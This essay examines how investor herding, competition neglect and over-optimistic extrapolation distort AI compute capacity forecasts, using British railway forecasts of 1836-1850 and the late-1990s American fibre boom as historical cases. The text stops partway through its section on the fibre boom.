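# Investor Herding and the Accuracy of AI Compute Buildout Forecasts

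## Herding, capacity forecasts and three ways a forecast can be wrong

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. How much compute will exist in a few years matters outside the industry because researchers use the figure to estimate when AI will reach given abilities, and some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount. A capacity forecast is an estimate of how much infrastructure will exist at a future date. For AI, the infrastructure is chips, buildings and electric power; in earlier booms it was railway track, optical fibre or machines for mining cryptocurrency.

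Data centres are expensive, so capacity forecasts rely on what investors say they will fund. But investors watch one another and may herd, which means investing or forecasting as others do instead of using their own information. If many of the plans behind a forecast are copies, there is less evidence for it than the number of plans suggests.

### Who forecasts AI compute, and in what units

Forecasts of AI compute draw on several sources. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres (including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta), tell shareholders their planned capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital spending by the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025 and cites forecasts of roughly double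 that for 2026. Chipmakers estimate their own sales. Utilities and grid operators count the large-load queue, the list of big customers asking for a connection. Bank analysts and research groups such as Epoch AI then combine figures like these into totals. Much of this work starts from the same few announcements, so forecasts that agree may rest on a single piece of evidence.

Their forecasts come in dollars, chips, gigawatts or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of real numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Converting between the units takes a few assumptions. Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training and draws 700 watts. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double the power, to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. One gigawatt therefore supports some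 700,000 such chips, with a combined peak of about 7 × 10^20 FLOP per second. If a company used all of them for one 100-day training run and got a third of the peak speed, the model's training compute would be about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

Every number in that chain can change. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a gigawatt built later yields more FLOP than one built now. Companies also divide their chips between training models and serving customers, and the split can't be inferred from the size of the power connection. Two forecasters can therefore agree on gigawatts and still differ severalfold on training compute.

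### Demand, delivery and continuation

In a hypothetical example, a country has 4 gigawatts of AI data centres. Developers announce 6 more, and a forecaster predicts 10 gigawatts in two years. Lenders back the plan because they expect customers to pay $100 billion a year for the computing. The forecaster then assumes capacity will keep growing two and a half times every two years, and predicts 25 gigawatts in four years.

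Two years later 9 gigawatts are running, and one site is still waiting for its transformers. The missing gigawatt is a delivery error, which occurs when developers build announced capacity late, in part or not at all. Customers are paying $40 billion a year. This is a demand error, in which use or revenue differs from the forecast that justified building. Lenders see the revenue and stop lending. After four years the country has 11 gigawatts, while the forecaster expected 25. This is a continuation error, which comes from assuming that a growth rate seen while money is plentiful will last after funding tightens.

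The capacity forecast looked good at the two-year mark, when it was off by a tenth, but it came true because lenders believed a demand forecast that was off by more than half. Developers build when confident lenders fund them, so a boom can make a capacity forecast come true whether or not customers ever arrive. A forecaster's good record on capacity during a boom is therefore weak evidence about demand, and weaker still about the years after the boom ends.

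Demand can also exceed the forecast. Economists have proposed several mechanisms that could lead many investors to make the same error at the same time, and not all of them involve copying.

### Information cascades

Two 1992 papers showed that sensible people can copy one another into a mistake. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) models decision makers who look at earlier choices because the people who made them might know something. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gave the result its usual name, an information cascade, which is a run of copied decisions in which each newcomer finds it reasonable to ignore what they privately know.

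Suppose a new type of data centre is equally likely to be profitable or unprofitable. Each investor has a private report on which it will be, and each report is right two times in three. The investors decide one after another, and each sees the earlier investors' decisions but not their reports.

Ada goes first and follows her report because she has no other information. Ben can infer her report from her choice. If his own report agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two reports cancel out, leaving him at even odds, and we assume he follows his own. So if Ada and Ben both invest, Cara knows that both had favourable reports. A report that is right two times in three doubles the odds in favour of whatever it supports, so two favourable reports bring the odds to four to one. An unfavourable report of her own would only halve the odds to two to one, so Cara invests whatever her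 report is. Dev, who goes next, knows this and learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, so he invests too, as does everyone after him.

Ada's and Ben's reports are both wrong one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3) and both right four times in nine. In the other four cases the two disagree, and the next pair starts afresh. Right cascades are therefore four times as common as wrong ones, so one cascade in five is wrong. A hundred investors may have invested on the basis of two reports. In the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, an undecided investor tosses a coin instead of following their own report. Ben's choice then reveals less about his report, and for equally accurate reports the paper's formula gives two wrong cascades in seven.

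Being wrong one time in five is still better than the one time in three an investor acting alone would be wrong, so copying is reasonable for each investor. It is a loss only compared with what the group could have known by pooling its reports. If 101 investors shared their reports and followed the majority, they would be wrong about three times in ten thousand. When the reports are less reliable, copying hardly helps. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) calculates that when each report is right 55 per cent of the time, the eventual cascade is wrong 43.4 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for an investor deciding alone.

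Cascades also depend on who happens to go first. Two favourable reports followed by two unfavourable ones lead everybody to invest, while the same four in the opposite order lead everybody to refuse. Cascades also break easily. Because they rest on the evidence of only two reports, one credible piece of bad public news is enough to make the next investor with an unfavourable report stay out. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), contrasts cascades with a setting where people can see each other's private signals and eventually settle on the right choice. Data-centre investors mostly can't see each other's signals, because companies announce that they will build but usually don't publish the contracts and usage figures behind the announcement.

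A serious objection to applying any of this to financial markets is that prices move. Bikhchandani and Sharma work through Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky's version, in which an asset turns out to be worth +1 or −1 and its price adjusts after each trade. If reports are right two times in three, the price starts at 0 and rises to 1/3 once Ada buys. Ben then values the asset at 0 if his report is unfavourable, and declines. If it is favourable, he values the asset at 3/5 and buys. Either way his choice reveals his report, so no cascade starts. In Avery and Zemsky's model, herding returns only when traders are also unsure how well informed the others are, so that poorly informed traders can mistake one another for experts.

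Physical construction lies somewhere between the two cases. The cost of chips, land and turbines does rise in a boom, but it need not rise by just enough to cancel what the last builder's decision revealed, so cascades can form more easily in construction than in share trading. Critics have also argued that cascades depend on all-or-nothing choices, because an investor who can choose any amount reveals more information through the amount chosen. Chari and Kehoe dispute this with a model in which cascades still occur when investors can choose both how much to invest and when.

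The experimental evidence is mixed. The 2021 survey describes field experiments in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect actions against their own signals. But Duffy et al. (2019) cite a meta-analysis of laboratory cascade experiments, which found that people generally overweight their private information and learn too little from others. If that holds outside the laboratory, real cascades are rarer than the arithmetic implies.

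*Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) drops the stylised assumption that investors decide one after another. In its model, entrepreneurs decide simultaneously whether to adopt a new technology, and see only roughly how many others are adopting. Their private signals share a common error because they read the same news and market reports. Occasionally, a poor technology arrives with a common error that makes it look very good. Many entrepreneurs adopt it, the rest take the high adoption as good news, and investment climbs. But everyone knows that the early signals may have been misleading, and this looks more likely each time adoption falls short of the most optimistic predictions. Eventually the most pessimistic entrepreneurs drop out, adoption no longer supports the optimistic view, and investment collapses without any outside shock.

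The two economists calibrated the model to the dot-com years, using disagreement among professional forecasters to set how much private information investors had, and it produced a boom and bust broadly like the real one. This shows that herding could cause such a cycle, but not that it caused the dot-com cycle. The model also helps explain continuation errors, because a growth rate measured halfway up the boom is largely the rate at which a belief was spreading, and there is no reason to expect that growth to continue once the belief fades.

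### Reputational herding

Cara thinks the investment is a good one, but professionals who manage other people's money may join in without believing that. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers will copy one another and ignore substantial private information to protect their standing in the labour market.

In their model, some managers are able and some are not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which are which. Able managers tend to see the same informative signal about the investment, while the others see only noise. Two managers who make the same mistake therefore look able but unlucky, while a manager who errs alone looks like someone who saw noise. As a result, the manager who decides second does best to copy the first, whatever their own signal.

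Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that paper, found that this kind of herding can occur without Scharfstein and Stein's assumption that able managers share their errors. If opinion initially leans even slightly towards an investment and the first manager invests, a second manager with a bad signal still thinks success more likely than failure. Employers reward managers whose decisions match the outcome, so the second manager also invests, and may do so even when the possible loss is large enough to make the investment a bad bet for the people whose money is at stake. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that this could explain why security analysts' errors are correlated without assuming that some shock surprised all of them.

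Pay can have the same effect. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model in which a fund manager's pay falls when a benchmark does better, so the manager shifts the portfolio towards the benchmark. In all these cases, the published position or forecast may differ from what its author privately expects, and the consensus is built from the published one.

### Competition neglect

Investors can also crowd into the same project without copying each other. Competition neglect occurs when they plan for rising demand but overlook the capacity that rivals are adding to meet it. Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson described this in a 2015 study of shipping, where ships are delivered two to four years after they are ordered. Owners order heavily when earnings are high, the ships all arrive together, and returns disappoint.

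L'Huillier, Lopez and Singh (2025) give a formula for the bias in *A Behavioral Foundation for the Investment Wedge*. A firm expects its typical rival to invest a weighted average of the firm's own planned investment and the normal level. A firm that puts full weight on its own plans understands that rivals have seen the same opportunity and will react as it does, while a firm that puts no weight on them expects rivals to invest at the normal level.

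In a hypothetical example, ten identical companies each normally build 1 gigawatt a year. Good news arrives, and each decides to build 3. With a weight of one half, each expects the typical company to build 2, halfway between 1 and 3, for a total of 20 gigawatts. Instead, they build 30. If customers will spend $300 billion on the new capacity regardless of its size, each company planned on $15 billion per gigawatt and gets $10 billion. The companies judged customer spending correctly, so the demand error, a third of expected revenue, comes entirely from misjudging how much the other nine would build. A forecaster who made the same mistake would put total capacity too low, at 20 gigawatts, and its revenue per gigawatt too high.

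When L'Huillier and colleagues add the bias to a standard model of the economy, the model produces overinvestment after good news and then underinvestment, with high share prices followed by poor returns. They attribute the bias to overconfidence and to slow feedback, since people who wait years for results get few chances to correct themselves. They also quote Joe Roth, a former head of Disney's film studio, on why so many expensive films open on the same weekends. Roth blamed hubris, saying that each studio thinks about its own story and marketing departments and forgets that the others are thinking the same way.

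Competition neglect comes from giving rivals too little attention, so it is close to the opposite of a cascade, which comes from deferring to them. But a company can do both if it takes its rivals' building as proof that demand is strong and then leaves that building out when it estimates its own revenue.

### What copying does to a consensus

People who want a single number for future compute often average several forecasts. Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel, and copying interferes with the cancelling. The relation is exact:

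squared error of the average = average squared error − variance

The variance here is the average squared difference between the forecasts and their mean. Each forecast's error is its difference from the mean plus the mean's difference from the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over the forecasts, the cross terms vanish because the differences from the mean add up to zero. The average squared error is therefore the variance plus the squared error of the mean.

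If actual capacity is 30 gigawatts, forecasts of 10, 20 and 60 have squared errors of 400, 100 and 900, which average about 467. Their variance is also about 467, so the errors cancel and the average forecast is exactly right. Forecasts of 10, 12 and 14 have a lower average squared error, about 327. But their variance is under 3, so averaging the forecasts removes very little of that error, and the consensus of 12 is 18 gigawatts too low.

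Copying moves a group from the first condition towards the second. Suppose the forecaster at 10 publishes first, and the other two each move halfway towards that number, so the forecasts become 10, 15 and 35. The average squared error falls from 467 to 217, an improvement by this measure, but the consensus, which was exactly right at 30, falls to 20.

Disagreement is not good in itself. Adding random noise to a forecast raises both the variance and the average error, and moving towards a better-informed colleague can help everyone. Convergence does harm when forecasters give up differences that carried information. This harm is hard to see from outside, because readers take a range of 10 to 14 as a sign of confidence and a range of 10 to 60 as a sign of ignorance.

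### Herding, or the same good news?

Investors with similar information who face similar decisions may act alike without copying each other. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this spurious herding and point out that it is efficient. Herding is intentional only if investors would have decided differently without seeing what others did, and records of who invested how much cannot show that. Bikhchandani and Sharma think it may be impossible to separate the two cases using data, because so many things can affect an investment decision. Researchers can try to subtract the effect of public news, but it is hard to say which news is relevant and often hard to measure it. If investors still cluster after that, telling a cascade from reputational herding would take data on investors' private expectations, which researchers mostly lack.

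Investors can make correlated mistakes, suffer a crash or overbuild without herding. In Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's model, investors' signals share an error, so they would err together even if they couldn't see one another, although watching one another makes it worse. A crash can also happen when investors respond correctly to good news but are unlucky. In *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, firms compete for a market in which the winner takes most of the revenue. That competition alone leads them to commit more capital than the return to society warrants, even though each firm may have an accurate idea of demand and its rivals' plans.

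Better evidence would come from the investors' own papers. A board is herding if it approves a project against its own staff's demand estimate and cites a competitor's announcement as the reason, but probably not if its estimates rose before the competitor moved. A board suffering from competition neglect would leave rivals' capacity out of its revenue projections, whereas one caught in a race would include it, foresee poor returns for the industry, and build anyway. Commitments that follow rivals' announcements in weeks with no other news would also suggest herding. Among forecasters, a sign of herding is estimates that cluster around the latest published figure more tightly than past accuracy would justify. Historians can sometimes find investors' internal papers in company archives or inquiry records after a boom, but outsiders mostly do not have them while it is still going on.

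## British railways, 1836 to 1850

Historians can check the forecasts behind Britain's early railways because Parliament made companies submit them. Railways were private businesses, but each needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell. Parliamentary committees wanted to know what a line would cost, what it would earn and who would pay for it. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) compared many of these forecasts with the results.

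Investors rushed into railways twice in these years. The first rush, in 1835 and 1836, paid for most of the 2,044 miles open in 1843. The second, which historians call the Railway Mania, expanded the network to 6,621 miles by 1850.

### How traffic takers forecast revenue

A small profession, the traffic takers, produced the revenue forecasts. Constantine Moorsom, a secretary of the London and Birmingham Railway, devised their method for the company's parliamentary hearings in 1832. Observers counted stage-coaches at chosen points on the existing roads, day and night for two weeks. They usually allowed ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse coach. The traffic taker then doubled the total, assuming that a faster and cheaper service would attract more travellers. Most forecasts assumed a fare of two old pence a mile (240 pence to the pound). For goods, traffic takers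 counted only existing road traffic and assumed no growth.

If 30 four-horse and 20 two-horse coaches passed each day, they carried about 460 people, and the forecast for the railway was 920 a day. If all 920 travelled the full length of a 100-mile line, they would pay about £280,000 a year.

The assumption that a railway would double passenger traffic rested on very little evidence. Between Liverpool and Manchester, daily passengers had risen from about 450 by coach to between 1,050 and 1,200 by train. The London and Birmingham's promoters described this as nearly a threefold increase and presumed that their own line would at least double existing traffic. Parliament passed their bill, and later promoters cited it as a precedent. The usual estimate of running costs, a third of revenue, had even less support. When a committee asked the engineer of the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway to justify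 it, he relied mostly on its being the most common figure in other companies' submissions.

### The forecasts of 1836 against the results of 1843

The historian M. C. Reed compared the 1836 estimates for six railways with their results in 1843. The six accounted for about a sixth of the capital in British railways. Odlyzko added up the figures:

| | 1836 estimate (£ million) | 1843 result (£ million) | Result as share of estimate |
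|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | 5.69 | 11.60 | 204% |
| Passenger revenue | 0.61 | 0.55 | 90% |
| Goods revenue | 0.43 | 0.29 | 66% |
| Total revenue | 1.05 | 0.84 | 80% |
| Running costs | 0.46 | 0.32 | 70% |
| Profit | 0.59 | 0.52 | 89% |
| Return on capital | 10.3% | 4.5% | |

Returns fell short mainly because the lines cost more to build than the engineers had estimated. At the estimated cost, the profit of 1843 would have been a return of about 9 per cent.

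The revenue gap had nearly closed by 1845. Industry-wide revenue per mile rose 13.5 per cent from 1843 to 1845, and Odlyzko thinks the six lines did at least slightly better, which would put them above 90 per cent of the forecast. The worst of them in 1843 was the Birmingham and Gloucester, which earned 60 per cent of its forecast revenue. Its promoters had planned it as part of a route to Bristol, and its traffic rose 67 per cent when the missing link opened.

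This accuracy owed a lot to luck. In the first half of 1843 the Edinburgh and Glasgow carried 50 per cent more passengers than forecast, but they paid 1.31 pence a mile instead of 2 and travelled 23 miles on average instead of 29. Passenger revenue was therefore about four fifths of the forecast (1.50 × 0.66 × 0.80 = 0.79). By 1844–45 the line's total revenue was within 7 per cent of its forecast. Traffic takers had assumed that traffic would jump once, when a line opened, and then stop growing. Their forecasts came true in 1845 only because traffic kept growing.

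### A bubble that paid

In 1840 the boom of the 1830s looked like a failure. Promoters had offered dividends of 10 to 15 per cent based on a couple of successful lines. Share prices then collapsed, and the country went through depressions and financial panics while the companies were still building. Investors had to keep paying because they had bought their shares with a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments, known as calls, as work went on. In January 1840, shareholders in a large group of railways, excluding the three large lines that had been running longest, had paid in £18.0 million for shares with a market value of £14.9 million (Odlyzko, 2010, *This time is different*). Some shareholders paid other people to take their shares to escape future calls.

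Then the lines opened and the economy recovered. The established railways' average dividend rose from 4.4 per cent of paid-up capital at the start of 1843 to 7.3 per cent in July 1847 (Campbell, 2012, *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*). Government bonds yielded about 3 per cent at the end of 1844. An investor who bought one original share in the London and South Western Railway and paid every later call for capital had put in £95.50 by the end of 1843, nearly twice the £50 first expected. The investor's shares were then worth £172.

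A critic who called railways a bubble in 1837 would have seemed right for about six years and then wrong. By 1845, investors who had ignored the critics of the 1830s and held on had done well, so they had a sensible reason to ignore the next warning too.

### How twice became four times

By 1845 nearly everyone, including the critics, believed that railway traffic had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations". A rough check would have shown that revenue had not exceeded them. Railways had cost about twice their estimates and were paying around 5 per cent, less than half of what promoters had promised. If revenue had also been twice the estimates, dividends would have been close to those promised.

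The belief survived because "traffic" could mean passengers or money, and passenger numbers were high. Samuel Smiles, then secretary of a railway company, listed 13 railways whose passengers in 1846 came to 230 per cent of the estimates. He didn't mention revenue, which was much closer to forecast because people made shorter trips and paid lower fares than the traffic takers had assumed.

Dionysius Lardner, a popular science writer, told railway investors in a book with a preface dated December 1835 to expect twice as many passengers as the coaches carried. In the next edition, dated June 1836, he raised the figure to three times. Two months later, at a scientific meeting in Bristol, he announced a law of fourfold increase, and others there objected that he had too little data. A week later, the directors of the Hull and Selby Railway quoted the fourfold figure to shareholders who were nervous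 about costs, and pointed out that their own forecast assumed not quite double. George Porter, the head of the Board of Trade's statistical department, wrote in an 1838 book that railways had quadrupled travel between the towns at either end in nearly every case. He repeated the sentence word for word in 1851, after the crash.

Investors who believed traffic would grow fourfold treated the official forecast as a minimum. If a traffic taker's forecast of doubled traffic implied a 7 per cent return, fourfold growth implied a much higher one, with ample room for rising costs. The spread of this belief resembled an information cascade, but a cascade should end at the first credible bad news, and the belief persisted after the losses it helped cause. Promoters gained from repeating it, and hardly anyone had a reason to check it.

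### The Railway Mania

Parliament's approvals grew fiftyfold in three years and then almost stopped:

| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment (£ million) | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 2,044 | 4.5 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 2,148 | 5.0 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 3,036 | 7.5 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 |
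| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 |

Railway spending peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, about 7 per cent of Britain's annual output. By then share prices had been falling for two years, and approvals had peaked in 1846. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko 2012) reports that the best-known index of railway shares stood at 167.9 in the summer of 1845 and had fallen 64 per cent, to 60.5, by the end of 1849.

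The instalment system explains much of this delay. Campbell (2013) argues in *Deriving the railway mania* that small deposits let investors take large positions in new railways, so many schemes could raise money at once, and that later calls for the remaining instalments pushed prices down. Companies that had started building usually preferred to finish and earn a small return rather than abandon the work and get nothing. Judged by construction alone, the boom was at its height in 1847.

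### What the railways would have had to earn

In November 1845 *The Times* printed a list of 1,263 new railway schemes that together required £563 million. Nobody expected all of them to go ahead, but by August 1846 investors could count £217 million of capital for lines already open, under construction or just authorised by Parliament. Many supporters expected at least 20,000 miles of railway within a few years, which would cost £400 million at the promoters' figure of £20,000 a mile. Odlyzko therefore concludes that investors should have expected railways to absorb £200 million to £400 million of capital by 1850.

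Many of those investors hoped for 10 per cent. In August 1846 the chairman of the London and North-Western Railway said he personally thought its 10 per cent dividend could not last, and the shares fell from about £235 to £223 in two days.

To earn a 10 per cent return on £200 million of capital, the railways needed £20 million of annual profit. If running the trains took a third of revenue, that meant £30 million of revenue, or £60 million on £400 million of capital. Their revenue in 1845 was £6 million, so investors were counting on a five- to tenfold increase in five years.

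The strength of this argument depends on the assumed 10 per cent return. Traffic takers' forecasts for the schemes of 1845 implied about 7 per cent, and some investors expected no more. To return 5 per cent on £200 million, with running costs at 40 per cent of revenue, the railways would have needed revenue of about £17 million a year, less than three times what they earned in 1845. Revenue doubled by 1850. Even 5 per cent was too much to hope for, but a quick look at the totals would not have shown that.

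Odlyzko also shows that the forecasts could not all be right. The government taxed coaches on their licensed capacity, and Porter had used the tax records to estimate that passengers travelled 358 million miles by coach in 1834. If railways carried twice that at two pence a mile, they would collect just under £6 million a year. Goods, in the same proportion to passengers as in 1845, would add about £3 million. The traffic takers' method therefore gave about £9 million a year for the whole country, while the forecasts for separate lines implied at least £24 million. The £9 million was too low because the method allowed for no growth, and the railways took £14.4 million in 1851. Still, a gap of £15 million should have made investors ask where the extra passengers would come from.

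Forecasts for rival railways counted many of the same travellers. If five companies proposed lines that could each carry a traveller for part of one journey, five traffic takers counted that traveller. Members of Parliament often asked whether a forecast allowed for rival proposals, and the usual answer was no. This failure to allow for rivals is called competition neglect. Utilities face a similar problem when developers ask several of them to power one data centre. In the 1830s John Stuart Mill doubted that both the Great Western and the London and Southampton could pay. Both did, because most of their passengers made local trips and the routes were well apart. The lines of the 1840s ran much closer together. One company's promoters forecast that a branch to Harrogate would earn £20,000 a year, but it earned £10,557 because three lines reached the town by the time it opened. The same company's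 shareholders investigated its accounts and found that the lines authorised before 1845 earned 7.65 per cent, those of 1845 earned 4.15 per cent and those of 1846 earned 0.07 per cent.

*The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual* (Odlyzko, 2016) describes an almost universal belief that railways made their money by carrying people between big cities. This mistaken belief made the crowding worse, because it led promoters to propose "direct lines" that ran as straight as possible and bypassed the towns in between. These lines competed for long-distance travellers and missed much of the local traffic. In the 1850s the engineer Robert Stephenson estimated that between 14 and 25 per cent of railway spending had been wasted.

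### Why the warnings failed

Most of the Mania's powerful critics warned about the wrong danger. *The Times* and *The Economist* argued that the country could not afford to build so fast, and thought the limit was £20 million or perhaps £30 million a year. George Hudson, who ran several railways, thought £70 million was affordable. Both sides assumed that the lines would be profitable once they opened. James Morrison, a Member of Parliament who wanted to slow the boom, campaigned against the high fares and excessive profits he expected from the railways. Odlyzko suspects that this sort of criticism encouraged people to invest.

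The economist John Ramsay McCulloch predicted losses, but he had been predicting poor returns since 1832, had been wrong about the lines of the 1830s, and gave no figures.

In October 1846, Lardner wrote in a survey of railways in the *Edinburgh Review* that existing lines needed £3,000 of revenue a mile to earn about 5 per cent. For the 9,000 miles that Parliament had authorised to do as well, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on them, and passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. This passage took up about 200 of the article's 25,000 words, and Lardner didn't say that investors were heading for ruin. Such a warning would not have carried much weight from him, because he had publicly doubted that steamships could cross the Atlantic shortly before they did, and had then eloped with another man's wife. The article also appeared a year after share prices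 peaked and two months after Parliament finished its record session. Odlyzko found one British editor who reprinted the passage, without comment, and at least two American writers who understood it. He thinks distance protected the Americans from the general mood, though two people are weak evidence for that.

Parliament's approval also reassured investors. In the autumn of 1845, the *Railway Record* told readers they could regard any scheme that passed Parliament as a profitable investment (Odlyzko, 2022, *The railway mania of the 1860s*). But the parliamentary committees had no way to correct for journeys that several companies had counted, and in 1846 Parliament stopped requiring revenue estimates.

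### Were investors irrational?

Odlyzko calls the Railway Mania a "collective hallucination", but Campbell disagrees. For each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, Campbell compared the dividend yields of established railways with those of 22 large companies in other industries. A low yield means that investors are paying a high price for each pound of dividend. Railway shares looked overpriced in 80 weeks. But investors reasonably pay more when a dividend is about to rise, and once Campbell allowed for dividend changes over the next two years, none of those weeks looked overpriced. When he allowed for changes over six years, 41 of them looked overpriced again. Campbell concludes that investors priced railways consistently but could see only about two years ahead, and that the bad harvests from 1845 and the financial crisis of 1847 would have been hard to predict.

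The growth of the network was easier to predict, because anyone could have added up the miles that Parliament had approved. Between 1847 and 1850 the ten largest railways increased their receipts by 44 per cent and their mileage by 110 per cent. Dividends also made railways look more profitable than they were. Odlyzko explains that a company could count revenue from the finished part of a new branch while paying no dividend on the branch's capital until the whole branch had opened. A company running 250 miles of line might therefore share its profits among the owners of only 150. Campbell's main test covers established railways that were paying dividends, whereas Odlyzko's strongest case is against the new lines. The two agree that investors failed to look beyond the next couple of years but disagree about whether that was excusable. Odlyzko has the stronger argument on the network's growth.

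Experienced investors paid for much of the railway boom. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, analysed the lists of people who had signed up to fund new railways. Merchants supplied 30.7 per cent of the capital and directors of existing railways 15.3 per cent, while women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, supplied 1.2 per cent. These figures probably understate small investors' share, because the list for the peak year left out anyone who subscribed less than £2,000, and subscribers could sell to others.

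*The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003) discusses a different theory, by the historian R. A. Bryer, that wealthy Londoners swindled middle-class investors in the provinces. The subscription lists are evidence against this theory, because members of the committees that promoted new railways put a lot of their own money into them and tended to choose lines that did worse in the long run. Odlyzko doesn't blame fraud for the losses either, since construction costs stayed just as high after the crash, when investors were watching more closely and hiring accountants.

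Herding explains part of the forecasting error. Engineers copied one another's running costs, and writers copied Lardner's multiplier. But investors could have made the same mistake without watching one another, because they all read that traffic had beaten the forecasts. Competition neglect explains more of the revenue shortfall on the new lines than herding does, and some lines were built because established companies wanted to keep rivals out. No historian has shown how many investors set aside their own doubts because others were buying.

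### The three errors

Demand fell well short of forecasts. Promoters of the schemes of 1845 forecast annual revenue equal to 11.4 per cent of construction costs. About 4,000 miles of the track that Parliament authorised between 1844 and 1846 were open by the end of 1850. At £20,000 a mile, the promoters' ratio implies revenue of £9.1 million a year from these lines, but Odlyzko estimates that they earned at most £6 million, at least a third less. Investors who wanted a 10 per cent return on the £246 million invested in railways by 1850 needed about £37 million of revenue a year, but the whole industry earned £12.7 million.

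Companies had built only about half of the roughly 8,000 miles that Parliament authorised in those three sessions. They finished a few more lines over the next few years and abandoned the rest. The industry still spent more than the £217 million that an investor could have added up in 1846, because the new lines cost far more than promised. Spending came to about £38,000 for each mile opened between 1845 and 1850, though some of that went into unfinished track. A forecast of spending would therefore have been met, but a forecast of mileage would have been much too high. Forecasters who convert AI companies' spending plans into gigawatts risk overestimating capacity in the same way.

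The East Anglian Railway missed its forecasts for length, construction cost and revenue. Its promoters told Parliament that they would build 87 miles at £8,786 a mile and collect £1,070 a mile each year. By the end of 1848 the company had stopped building after 68 miles, at £18,342 a mile, and in 1855 it collected £687 a mile.

The largest error was expecting the boom to continue. Spending never reached the £70 million a year that Hudson predicted, and it fell from its 1847 peak to under £10 million in 1851. Some supporters expected a 20,000-mile network within a few years, but the network reached that length around 1914, about six decades later than they had forecast.

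Demand kept growing after funding became scarce. Revenue doubled between 1850 and 1860, although revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. In 1846 Morrison wrote that railway profits might match the £28 million interest on the national debt in 20 or 30 years, and they did so in 1875. The more optimistic investors of 1846 had expected profits that high by about 1850.

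## American long-distance fibre, 1996 to 2002

In the late 1990s more than a dozen American companies built long-distance networks of optical fibre, glass strands that carry data as pulses of light. They expected Internet traffic to fill the networks. Fibre investors believed that this traffic doubled every 100 days, much as railway investors had believed that a new line multiplied traffic by four. Internet traffic did grow roughly that fast in 1995 and 1996, but its growth had slowed before the companies laid most of the fibre.

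### Where the 100 days came from

Until the end of 1994, the US government's National Science Foundation paid for the main American backbone, the long-distance links that join local networks. It also published traffic figures, which showed traffic doubling every year and reaching about 16 terabytes (trillion bytes) in December 1994. Commercial carriers then took over and mostly kept their figures private. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), two researchers at AT&T, estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that backbones carried about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996, more than ninety times as much as two years earlier. Traffic had therefore doubled every 112 days on average. Web browsers had turned a tool for scientists into a consumer service, and flat monthly fees let people stay connected for longer.

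UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, ran the largest backbone. In 1997 Inktomi, which sold software for saving network capacity, published a paper quoting an estimate by UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, that traffic was doubling every 100 days. The journalist Yochi Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, calls this the first formal mention of the figure. Coffman and Odlyzko found that Inktomi's data stopped at the end of 1996, when the fast growth also stopped.

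The U.S. Department of Commerce then repeated the claim in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (April 1998), which stated the doubling as a fact on page 2 and credited the estimate to UUNET on page 8. The Associated Press attributed the claim to the government. Companies then copied it into share prospectuses and investor presentations, according to ClickZ, an online trade publication. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, also repeated it, and Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for both agencies. An investor who saw the figure in an official report, a newspaper and a prospectus was therefore seeing the same company's claim each time.

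UUNET's managers were mostly describing the growth of their own network's capacity. O'Dell (2000), in *The future of the Internet*, told an audience at Stanford that this capacity doubled every four months or so. He measured it in OC-12 miles, each of which is one mile of a link that carries 622 million bits a second. UUNET's American network grew from 5,281 OC-12 miles in mid-1997 to 268,794 in mid-1999, doubling about every 130 days. Investors mistook the growth of one company's capacity for the growth of all Internet traffic, and then used it to justify adding more cable and equipment.

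Even insiders sometimes confused traffic with capacity. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) describes an exchange at a 1998 conference between the engineer Bob Lucky and John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's Internet business. Lucky asked about traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and each seems to have thought they were discussing the same thing. Sometimes the speaker was at fault. In September 2000 UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the *Washington Post* that Internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. About three months later, Odlyzko reports, O'Dell wrote in an email that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold.

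Wall Street used the claim to argue that there could never be too much fibre. Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, recommended the fibre company Level 3 in April 1998 by comparing bandwidth to an attic, which always gets filled. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry each second. In 2000 Level 3's head, James Crowe, told analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, so American fibre could not possibly meet demand in the next few years.

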